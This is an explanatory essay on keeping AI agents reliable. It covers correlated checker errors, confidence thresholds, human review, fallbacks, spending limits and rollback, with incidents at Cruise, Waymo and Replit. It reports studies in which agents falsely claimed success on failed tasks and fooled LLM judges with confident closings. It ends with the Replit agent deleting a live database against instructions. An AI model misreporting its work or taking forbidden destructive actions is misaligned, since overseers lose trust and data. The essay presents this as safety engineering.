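If two checkers each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both err in 1% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both err in 5.5% of cases, so the second checker catches 45% of the first one's errors instead of 90%.

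The founding experiment on the subject tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system chooses a result by voting on the versions' outputs. For Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification. Each version then went through a million tests, according to the engineer Ganssle. The versions were individually very reliable, but Brilliant, Knight and Leveson's *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990) reports that several failed on the same input much more often than if their failures had been independent.

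Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it. One experiment can show that separately written programs don't always fail independently, but not how much protection voting loses elsewhere. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need.

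Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that the question has become practical again because AI makes extra versions of a program easy to produce. But these versions may share a misunderstanding. Suppose the shop's rule allows returns within 30 days of delivery, and a coding agent takes it to mean 30 days from purchase. Any tests the agent writes will probably contain the same mistake, so its program will pass them. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that a second agent helps only if it doesn't pick up the first one's interpretation, for instance by reading its code. Even then, two copies of one model may misread the rule in the same way.

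Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer much more often than random guessing would produce:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
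|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, because accurate models would give the same right answer and all be marked wrong. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others. Whatever the reason models agree on a wrong answer, it can still win a vote.

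Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects can't count on another model to accept them.

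Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested shared failures more directly by changing which models worked together. In 18,000 tasks, one agent handed its work to another, and fixed rules decided whether each had failed. When both agents used the same Mistral model, both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. In 90% of the tasks where at least one agent failed, both did. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between their failures. Using one from a different company did not reduce it significantly further, although the researchers had predicted it would.

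The exact figures may not apply to two checkers that work separately, because an agent that continues another's work can also inherit its mistakes. Still, the improvement from changing the model suggests that sharing a model is part of the problem.

These results look very different from those of Meyerson and colleagues, who ran the same model twice on 10,000 random steps of the puzzle and found no step where both runs were wrong. The difficulty of the tasks probably explains much of the difference. The puzzle steps were easy, so most errors were random slips. The figures from Bhardwaj and colleagues imply that each agent failed on about 38% of tasks, many of which may have been too hard for the model on any attempt. Voting is good at removing random slips, but it doesn't help when the model lacks the knowledge a task requires.

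Adding more agents doesn't solve this. A formula in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows the limit for agents that estimate a quantity, such as the value of a damaged coat. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, m agents provide as much information as

m / (1 + ρ × (m − 1))

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, three agents are worth 1.5 independent ones, ten are worth 1.8, and no number of agents is worth more than two.

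If designers don't assume that stages fail independently, they can guarantee very little about overall reliability from each stage's success rate alone. Four stages that each succeed 75% of the time might never all succeed together, because each could fail on a different quarter of the tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend measuring how often stages succeed together and calculating the lowest overall reliability consistent with the results. For one four-stage system, adding more joint measurements raised the guaranteed success rate from 25% to 41%.

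Before paying for a second checker for the refund agent, the shop should therefore count how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. A check that uses different information may help more than another language model. For example, the warehouse could weigh each returned parcel and compare the result with the item's weight. This wouldn't reveal a torn sleeve, but it could reveal an empty box that no model could detect from the customer's photograph.

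## Detecting likely errors and passing them to a person

Some errors get past every preventive measure, but the shop can still stop a wrong refund if someone notices the mistake before the money is sent. The refund agent could hold its least certain decisions for staff to review. In the loss formula, this raises d, the chance of detecting a failure in time. It works only if those decisions include many of the agent's errors and the staff notice them.

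### Acting only when confident

Researchers call this approach selective prediction. The system gives each case a confidence score, acts on the cases above a threshold and abstains on the rest. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when abstaining is better than risking an error.

Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Neither measure means much alone. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a system that always abstains has zero coverage and no defined selective risk. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares systems at the same coverage.

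Varying the threshold produces a risk–coverage curve. Suppose the shop has not yet taken any preventive measures, so wrong amounts cost it $30,000 a month and disclosures $20,000. The table shows an invented curve for 100,000 requests, assuming that each review costs $2 and that staff catch every error in the cases they review.

| Least confident requests sent to staff | Share of all errors among them | Error rate of the rest | Cost of review | Loss avoided | Net gain |
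|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.01% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2% | 25% | 0.77% | $4,000 | $12,500 | $8,500 |
| 5% | 42% | 0.62% | $10,000 | $21,000 | $11,000 |
| 10% | 60% | 0.45% | $20,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| 20% | 78% | 0.28% | $40,000 | $39,000 | −$1,000 |

If the shop sends 10% of requests to staff, they see 600 wrong amounts and six disclosures. Correcting the wrong amounts saves $18,000 a month, and correcting the disclosures saves $12,000. The review costs $20,000, so a shop that counted only the wrong amounts would conclude that it loses $2,000 a month. When both kinds of error are counted, the review breaks even if staff catch two thirds of the errors they see. Even if staff caught every error, the shop would do slightly better to send only 5% of requests, because reviewing the next 5% costs another $10,000 and avoids only another $9,000 in losses.

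Like the checking program, the review stops being worthwhile once the shop has moved the calculation into code and restricted the agent's access to data. Reviewing 10% of requests would then save at most $2,400 a month, at a cost of $20,000.

The curve depends only on how well the confidence scores rank the requests, so calibration alone is not enough. If a calibrated agent is equally confident on every request, picking its least confident 10% is the same as picking 10% at random. Reviewing those requests would cost $20,000 and avoid about $5,000 in losses.

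An agent can also rank its decisions well without being well calibrated. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent's confidence differed from its success rate by about 13 percentage points on average. Still, at a confidence threshold of 50%, only one of the 251 decisions it made alone was invalid. Raising the threshold to 95% reduced the share of decisions it made alone from 69% to 44%, although almost no errors were left to remove.

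Calibration helps the shop choose a threshold in advance. A review is worthwhile only if the chance of a wrong amount is above one in 15, so the shop should hold requests when the agent's confidence is below about 93%. If the agent is overconfident, this threshold lets through many requests that the shop should have held.

### How well agents recognise their own errors

Developers can get a confidence score by asking the model for one, by using the probabilities it gave to its words, or by running it several times and comparing the answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had small models check their own answers. Among the 80% of science questions with the highest self-check scores, Qwen-7B got 27% wrong, compared with 37% when the 80% were chosen by average word probability. On questions about common misconceptions, the error rate fell only from 44% to 40%, and a score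 based on the total probability of the answer did better than self-checking.

How well an agent's confidence predicts errors depends on when it is measured. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five models difficult research questions and asked for their confidence at every step. After the last step, confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an average score of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. Halfway through, none of the signals they tried exceeded 0.60, and combining several didn't help. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their confidence in the first was a poor guide to whether the final answer was correct. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch.

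Li, Yu and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish and then using its final confidence to decide whether to start again. This suits the refund agent because the shop can hold the payment until the end. It is less suitable for an agent whose early steps delete files or send messages.

Earlier warnings may be possible in customer service. *TRACER* (2026) detected 72% of GPT-4.1 mini's failures on retail tasks within the first fifth of the conversation. A detection rate is meaningful only alongside the false alarm rate, however, because a monitor that flags every conversation would detect every failure.

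Agents can't be relied on to report their own failures. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 361 desktop computer tasks. The agent failed 71 and ended 64 of those by claiming success. In about 9,100 calls, it never used its command for declaring failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. The figure was 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result.

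Having a second language model judge the transcript worked little better. The judges Advani tested never scored above 0.65 on the customer service tasks, because they treated a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the job. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. For a refund, the shop needs neither a judge nor a classifier, because ordinary code can check whether the payment exists.

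Some failures leave no such record, but an outside monitor may still detect signs of trouble. Kumar and colleagues built one that looks for repeated actions, unusual changes on the screen and phrases such as "not working". It adds up the evidence at each step and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The monitor caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end of the run, and raised false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs. Its statistical guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed failures.

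Such a monitor would be less useful to the shop, because the refund agent fails much less often. At the same rates, 1,000 wrong amounts among 100,000 requests would produce 423 correct alarms and 6,534 false ones. Only about one alarm in 16 would be correct.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can add a guarantee to a confidence score, which has none on its own. It gives a list of possible answers, rather than a single one, that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version.

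Suppose a shop uses a neural network to label photographs of returned goods as torn, stained, faded or undamaged. Staff have labelled 500 photographs that were not used to train the network. The shop wants the network to list the possible labels for each photograph, and it wants 90% of these lists to contain the right label.

1. For each photograph, the shop subtracts the probability that the network gave to the right label from 1. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
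2. It sorts the 500 scores and takes the 451st, because 90% of 501, rounded up, is 451. Suppose this score is 0.8.
3. For each new photograph, it lists every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8, or 0.2.
4. If the list has one label, the agent acts on it. Otherwise the photograph goes to staff.

The guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(right label is on the list) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

Here α is the permitted share of misses, 10%, and n is the number of labelled photographs. The true rate is therefore between 90% and 90.2%, ignoring ties. This is because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 500, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501, so the probability that its score is among the lowest 451 is 451/501.

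The guarantee holds however bad the network is. But a bad network produces long lists, and the shop then sends nearly everything to staff.

The 90% is an average over all photographs. If nine in ten show clothing and the lists for those are right 95% of the time, the shop can meet its target even if the lists for electronics are right only 45% of the time. The shop can calibrate clothing and electronics separately if it has enough labelled photographs of each.

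The guarantee also doesn't cover the photographs on which the agent acts alone. If half of all lists have a single label, all the misses could be in that half, and the agent would then be wrong 20% of the time when it acts. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a separate procedure for models that abstain.

The argument assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, and changing the model's settings is enough to break this assumption. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models. They changed each model's temperature and the precision of its stored numbers, which companies often reduce to save memory. On one set of exam questions with a 90% target, the lists contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. With the same models and questions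 but different settings, the average fell to 63.9%, and to 50.8% in the worst case.

The effect varied widely, and some changes made the lists longer than necessary. A shop that rents its model may not learn that the provider has changed a setting. If it knows the possible settings, it can calibrate under each one and use the most cautious threshold, but more requests will then go to staff. When the subject changes, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to the old cases most similar to the new ones. This improved coverage on exam questions, but the shop would need to know what the new cases are like.

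### Unfamiliar inputs

A model can be confidently wrong about something unlike anything in its training data. To handle such cases, Saria and Subbaswamy proposed rejecting inputs that are far from the training data. Many detectors measure this distance using the model's internal features, and others use the model's uncertainty about its answer.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither a network's uncertainty about an input nor the distance of the input's features from those of the training data measures unfamiliarity. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs may confidently call an airplane a cat, and it may be unsure about an ordinary photograph of a dog. In one experiment, they trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. A distance-based detector scored 0.537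 at telling the dogs from the familiar images, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped.

A detector's performance also depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested detectors on a small language model, and its own method scored 0.99 on Twitter posts but only 0.68 on reports. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector varies with the domain and the model. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work in a particular deployment.

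Ordinary code can check the operating limits that the shop has written down, such as an order's age, currency and product category, so the refund agent doesn't need a statistical detector for those. A detector might help with inputs that nobody listed, such as a new kind of doctored photograph, but the shop can't test the detector on them in advance.

### Sorting mammograms by risk

A randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden provides evidence for sorting cases by an AI score. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and the trial compared this practice with AI-supported reading in about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports the main results.

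In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or more. A radiologist always decided whether to recall the woman. Mammograms that the program couldn't score went through the normal procedure.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, analysed the first 80,000 women. In the AI group, the 7% of mammograms with a score of 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers that screening detected.

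The full trial had these results, with the workload and detection figures from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*:

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of cancers detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
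| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one, were 12% less common in that group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, which was enough for the trial's main purpose of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

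The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate the benefit to patients. Screening detected 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group's interval cancer rate corresponds to only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could show how many there were of each kind.

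The trial tested the sorting together with the marks on suspicious areas, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also used one AI system at one reading centre, with mostly experienced radiologists. Most importantly for the refund agent, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test leaving low-risk cases to the AI alone. It does support using a score to decide which cases people should examine more closely.

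### When human review fails

Review can fail because people trust the system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Lång and colleagues hoped to benefit from this bias. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer.

The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, which Lång and colleagues interpret as a sign that the scores caused no harmful bias. But that rate does not count cancers that radiologists dismissed because of a low score. The later result on interval cancers is better evidence, and it is reassuring, though too imprecise to rule out a small effect. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may rely on the system too much once they know it is safe.

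Fatigue is a greater danger when errors are rare, because staying alert is much harder. In the trial, radiologists had to read 14 mammograms with a score of 10 to find one cancer, 212 with scores of 8 or 9, and about 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7. At 50 readings an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would find a cancer every 17 minutes among mammograms with a score of 10, but only once in 100 hours among those with scores of 1 to 7. Sorting helps the shop in the same way, because about one in 17 of the held requests contains an error, compared with one in 99 of all requests.

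Some reviewers start to rubber-stamp, approving whatever they receive without checking it. If the shop's staff did this, the shop would pay $20,000 a month for nothing. It might also neglect other checks because it believed a person was catching the errors, much as the experts feared with the Radiation Planning Assistant.

The review can also lose money if staff are only partly attentive. If they catch half the errors they see, they save the shop $15,000 a month, which is $5,000 less than the review costs. They may also introduce errors. If they wrongly change 1% of the roughly 9,400 correct requests they see, and each mistake costs $30, the shop loses another $2,800. Staff would then have to catch 76% of the errors for the review to break even.

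Reviewers also need enough time for each request. At a wage of $24 an hour, the $2 for each review pays for five minutes, and 10,000 reviews take about five full-time employees. If returns double in January and staffing stays the same, each request gets two and a half minutes. The number of reviews may more than double if many of the new requests are unusual, because a larger share will fall below the confidence threshold. Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco blackout arose this way.

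Human review suits actions that can be delayed, and the shop can at least make a customer wait. When there is no time to wait, as in a moving car, the system needs an automatic guard. Even if the Uber test car had raised an alarm as soon as its sensors detected the woman, a person would have had only 5.6 seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake.

### Making review work

The shop can hold each doubtful refund until somebody approves it, so that a long queue delays refunds instead of letting them through unchecked. It should also limit the number of requests it sends to staff so that they have time to read them. Both rules slow down some correct refunds, but this is usually less harmful than an irreversible mistake.

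Reviewers should form their own opinion before they see the agent's. In the Swedish trial, radiologists first read each mammogram without the program's marks, although they already knew its risk score. The shop could show staff the receipt, the order and the relevant rule before the agent's recommendation. The agent's wording may be another reason to show its recommendation last. The language models that Advani tested as judges rated a task as more complete when the agent used confident wording, whatever the outcome, and people may make the same mistake.

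The reviewer's experience and authority also matter. In the trial, only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read mammograms alone, and they could overrule the program. A clerk who needs a manager's permission to reject the agent's decision, or who must meet a quota of approvals, has a strong reason to agree with it.

The shop can test the review by adding known errors to the queue, with safeguards so that none leads to a real payment. If staff catch 80 of 100, their true detection rate is probably between 71% and 87%, which is above the two thirds needed to break even. But if staff also introduce errors at the rate assumed above, this result doesn't show whether the review breaks even.

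Staff should also check a random sample of the requests that the agent handled alone, since the held requests can't show how many errors the threshold missed. If the invented curve is right, 1,000 such requests will contain only four or five errors, so the shop would need to combine several months of samples to find out whether the least confident 10% contain 60% of the errors.

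## Measures that limit harm once a failure has happened

Some wrong refunds will get past the agent, the checks and the staff who review doubtful cases. The shop can still limit the harm by stopping the agent, restricting it to simpler work, capping what it can spend, or undoing what it has done. These measures can fail or make things worse. In 2023, for instance, a driverless car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while pulling over for safety after a collision.

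### Stopping, or continuing with less

Some systems can reach a safe state more easily than others. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue of checks from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, compares two machines that can no longer perceive their surroundings. A robot vacuum cleaner can simply switch off, but a moving driverless car may have to slow down gradually and send warning signals.

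The catalogue requires a stop function for AI systems that could injure people or cause very high financial losses. This function must override every other function and stay active until someone explicitly resets it. The shop could build one into its payment service rather than into the agent, so that it works even if the agent fails to follow an instruction to stop.

The alternative to stopping is graceful degradation, in which a system loses function gradually. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) distinguishes two uses of the term. In engineering, it means that a system keeps as much of its performance as it can when parts break, and in machine learning, that a model's performance falls as little as possible when its inputs differ from its training data. For example, a drone surveying a disaster might report that an area is flooded even if it can't tell what kind of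 land is under the water. Similarly, the refund agent could confirm that a return arrived in time and leave staff to decide the refund amount.

A model can give a coarser answer only if there is some sign that the precise one is doubtful. That sign can be missing, and Dymond gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In the one game it lost to a world champion, AlphaGo was highly confident of winning until a single move changed the game.

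Poretschkin and colleagues recommend that a system keep its basic functions running after a brief, isolated failure if the risk is manageable, and move to a safe state if the risk becomes uncontrollable. For example, a driverless car that can no longer locate an object ahead with certainty may continue for a moment if its last reliable measurement put the object far enough away for the car's speed. Otherwise it should brake. The designers therefore have to calculate what distance is enough at each speed.

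### Handing over to a simpler controller

In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller does the normal work. A monitor watches the system and hands control to a simple, well-tested controller if the system gets close to a safety limit. Engineers then need strong assurance only for the monitor and the simple controller.

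The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Take a warehouse cart that a neural network steers toward a stationary shelf. The simple controller only brakes. The monitor checks the cart at regular intervals and switches if

d ≤ v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / (2b)

Here d is the distance to the shelf, v is the cart's speed, t is the time between checks, a is the cart's maximum acceleration and b is its deceleration under braking. The first two terms give the furthest the cart could travel before the next check. The last term is its braking distance from the highest speed it could have reached by then.

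If the cart is moving at 2 metres per second, can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and brake at 2, and is checked ten times a second (all invented figures), the monitor must switch to braking when 1.31 metres remain. The cart can stop from that speed in 1 metre, but if the monitor waited until then, it might be too late to stop by the next check. The monitor should return control to the network only when there is some distance to spare, or the two controllers may keep alternating.

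This guarantee depends on measuring d correctly. Like the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, the monitor should not get its information from the network it checks, or it will never react to a shelf that the network fails to detect. A separate distance sensor would be safer, if it doesn't miss the same objects.

### Limiting how far a failure spreads

A similar calculation applies to money. Suppose the shop wants its agent to pay out at most $8,000 in any hour. If ten payments of up to $100 can be in progress at once, the payment service has to stop accepting new ones once it has paid out $7,000.

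At 100,000 requests a month, the agent handles about 140 an hour. Suppose it normally pays out $5,000 an hour, and one night a faulty price table makes it pay $100 on every request, or $14,000 an hour. If nobody notices for eight hours, the shop overpays by $72,000. With the limit, payments stop after 34 minutes and the shop overpays by about $5,100. But if the limit resets every hour, the agent starts paying again each time, and the shop overpays by about $41,000 by morning. The payment service should therefore stay off until a person has found the cause.

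Spending limits don't help against small errors. If the agent overpays 1% of customers by $30 each, its payments rise by only $42 an hour, which is far too little to reach the limit.

A circuit breaker limits failures in the connections between programs. It passes calls from the agent to a service and counts how many fail. If too many fail within a short period, it rejects all further calls for a while to give the service time to recover. It then lets a few trial calls through and resumes normal service if they succeed. Pan and colleagues list runaway retries among the ways an agent can fail, and circuit breakers among the controls for failures that spread between agents. Without a breaker, if the refund agent tried every failed lookup 20 times, it would send a failing order service 2,800 lookups an hour instead of 140.

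Automatic resumption suits lookups, because a failed trial call does no harm. It suits payments much less well, since a faulty agent can complete three trial payments without any technical error and still send the wrong amount each time.

Staged release limits how many customers a faulty new version reaches. Suppose a new version of the agent gets 10% of amounts wrong, where the old one got 1% wrong. Over three days and 10,000 requests, it would cost the shop an extra $27,000. If the shop gave the new version only 5% of requests, the extra cost would be $1,350. The fault would also be easy to notice, because the new version would make 50 errors in 500 requests instead of the usual five.

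A trial this short would probably miss rare failures such as bulk deletions. The shop also has to keep the old version ready to take over again, which can be difficult if the new version has changed the record format.

### Undoing what an agent has done

Keeping copies makes deletions reversible, but other actions are harder to undo. The shop can correct a wrong refund with a second payment or a charge, although the customer may have noticed and complained by then. It can't recall a sent email, but it can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes so that a person or program can cancel them. It can also put the irreversible step last, so that the agent sends money only after every other step has succeeded.

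Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested how much undoing helps an agent that repairs cloud services, the large networks of computers behind many websites. Their system, also called STRATUS, treats each attempted repair as a transaction:

1. It records the current state of the service.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
3. It compares the severity of the problem before and after. Severity is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and machines out of action.
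4. If severity has not risen, it keeps the changes. Otherwise it reverses them, starting with the most recent.

If the service is still unhealthy, STRATUS tries another repair, up to nine times. It rejects commands it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues ran the system with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 13 repair problems in simulated cloud services, then removed the undo step and the retries:

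| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying solved only one more problem when each new attempt started from the damage left by the last one, but seven more when that damage was undone first. The sample is small, and the model tested, GPT-4o, is now old. A newer model would probably succeed more often on its first attempt, so undo would add less.

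On a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved nine. But in eight of the problems, restarting the failed components removed the artificial fault. Restarting wouldn't fix a wrong setting or broken hardware. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that evidence for practices such as rollback in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, with only one study from real operation.

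Chen and colleagues also prove that STRATUS never leaves a service in a worse state than it found it, provided that undo always works perfectly. Reading data changes nothing, the system keeps a repair only if severity has not risen, and undoing a repair restores the earlier state. They acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when a repair affects an application's own data or systems outside the cloud.

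The guarantee also covers only the states before and after each transaction. In one example, a faulty update raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the system returns it to 15, and customers would experience the outage in between. Severity also measures only what the designers chose to count, so a repair that cleared every alert but exposed customers' data would still satisfy the guarantee.

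The shop could use this method to repair its order service but not to decide refunds, because the agent can't try several amounts on a customer to find out which is right. The shop could still adopt the rule that an agent may take an action only if it can be reversed, unless a person approves an exception.

### Specifying a fallback

A plan to switch to a backup when something goes wrong must be detailed enough to build and test. Poretschkin and colleagues require designers to state when the fallback takes over, which functions it keeps, how fast it must respond, how reliable it must be and for how long. Designers must also state when the system has to switch from the fallback to a safe state, and the most damage they will accept during that switch.

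Suppose the shop writes a simple program that takes over from the agent when the order service fails. The program uses a copy of the order records that the shop updates every hour.

| Requirement | Refund agent's fallback |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Five of the last 20 order lookups fail |
| Functions kept | Refunds up to $30 on orders in the copy; all other requests wait for staff |
| Response time | Five seconds, with no new payments in between |
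| Reliability | At most 1% wrong amounts, for up to four hours |
| Change to the safe state | The copy is four hours old, or the fallback has paid out $5,000 |
| Safe state | No payments; the program saves requests and tells customers to expect a delay |
| Greatest loss during the change | $300, from ten payments of up to $30 already in progress |

Filling in the table reveals a staffing problem. The shop receives about 560 requests in four hours. If the fallback can handle 40% of them, staff must handle the other 336, which takes 28 hours of work at five minutes each. The shop has to decide who will do that work, or how long customers can wait.

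Poretschkin and colleagues also want designers to trigger each fallback deliberately, including the change from reduced service to the safe state, and to test the whole chain in its real operating environment before the system goes into use. In the shop, these tests could reveal a gap in the hourly copy. Suppose the agent refunds a jacket at 9:40, the order service fails at 9:45, and the customer asks again at 9:50. The copy dates from 9:00 and doesn't include the refund, so the fallback refunds the jacket a second time. To prevent this, the payment service needs its own list of refunded items.

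The test might not reveal errors that the copy shares with the original. If the return period for shoes is wrong in the order service, it is wrong in the copy too, and the fallback makes the same mistake as the agent. The shop could avoid this common-cause failure by giving the fallback a separate, much shorter table that staff have checked by hand.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again, according to a timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) compiled from the investigators' reports. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

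The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move over, but an error in its map contributed to the maneuver.

Consultants hired by Cruise found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense. The car carried out its fallback as designed, but the fallback didn't suit the situation. The car had lost track of the pedestrian just before the impact, and its laser sensors had a poor view of the area close to it. It therefore chose its fallback using the same incomplete information that had contributed to the collision. One side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't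 identify them as a person's.

The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because of a different measurement, wheel slip. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's movement, which made one of the wheels slip, and about four seconds into the manoeuvre this triggered a restricted mode. The safeguard worked because it didn't need to recognise a person. The car then slowed gradually and took another three seconds to stop, although the investigators' report calls this an "immediate stop". Without the safeguard, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

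Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but this was too late. One of them recalled that the car "was already pulling over", according to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

A better specification would have kept the car still after any collision that might involve a person. Koopman argues that the car should not move until the position of every pedestrian and cyclist is clear, including anyone who may be underneath it, and that a short wait for remote help is justified even if the car blocks traffic. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software. The crash began with a human driver. Better software after the impact could have prevented the injuries from the dragging, though it would not have prevented the first injuries.

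### The Waymo cars that waited

The Waymo cars that blocked streets during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025 had a more cautious fallback of waiting for a person's confirmation. Waymo acknowledged that slow responses added to the congestion. Koopman told Fortune that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" by the company, not a software failure in the cars.

The fallback had limited capacity. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request (invented figures). Together they can answer 20 requests a minute, which is plenty when five arrive each minute. But if 100 cars send requests at once, the last car waits five minutes for an answer. Repeated tests of one car at one dark light would not reveal this problem.

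Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so workers might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also affected mobile networks. Waymo's explanation concerns the backlog, so lost connections may have played little part that day. But a fallback that relies on a mobile network is a poor choice for a power cut, because the cut can disable the traffic lights and the network together. An earthquake could do the same and leave hundreds of cars blocking routes that ambulances need.

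During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It has since updated the software to give cars information about regional outages, which is meant to help them act more decisively and pull over without overwhelming the remote staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis to prevent future power outage* (2025).

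A fuller specification would limit how many cars may wait for confirmation at once and how long each may wait. It would also define what a car does if nobody answers. For example, the car could treat the intersection as a four-way stop if that is safe, and otherwise park clear of it. The company could test these rules on a simulated fleet with the traffic lights and the mobile network both switched off.

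### The Replit agent that deleted a database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which contained records on more than 1,000 company executives. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

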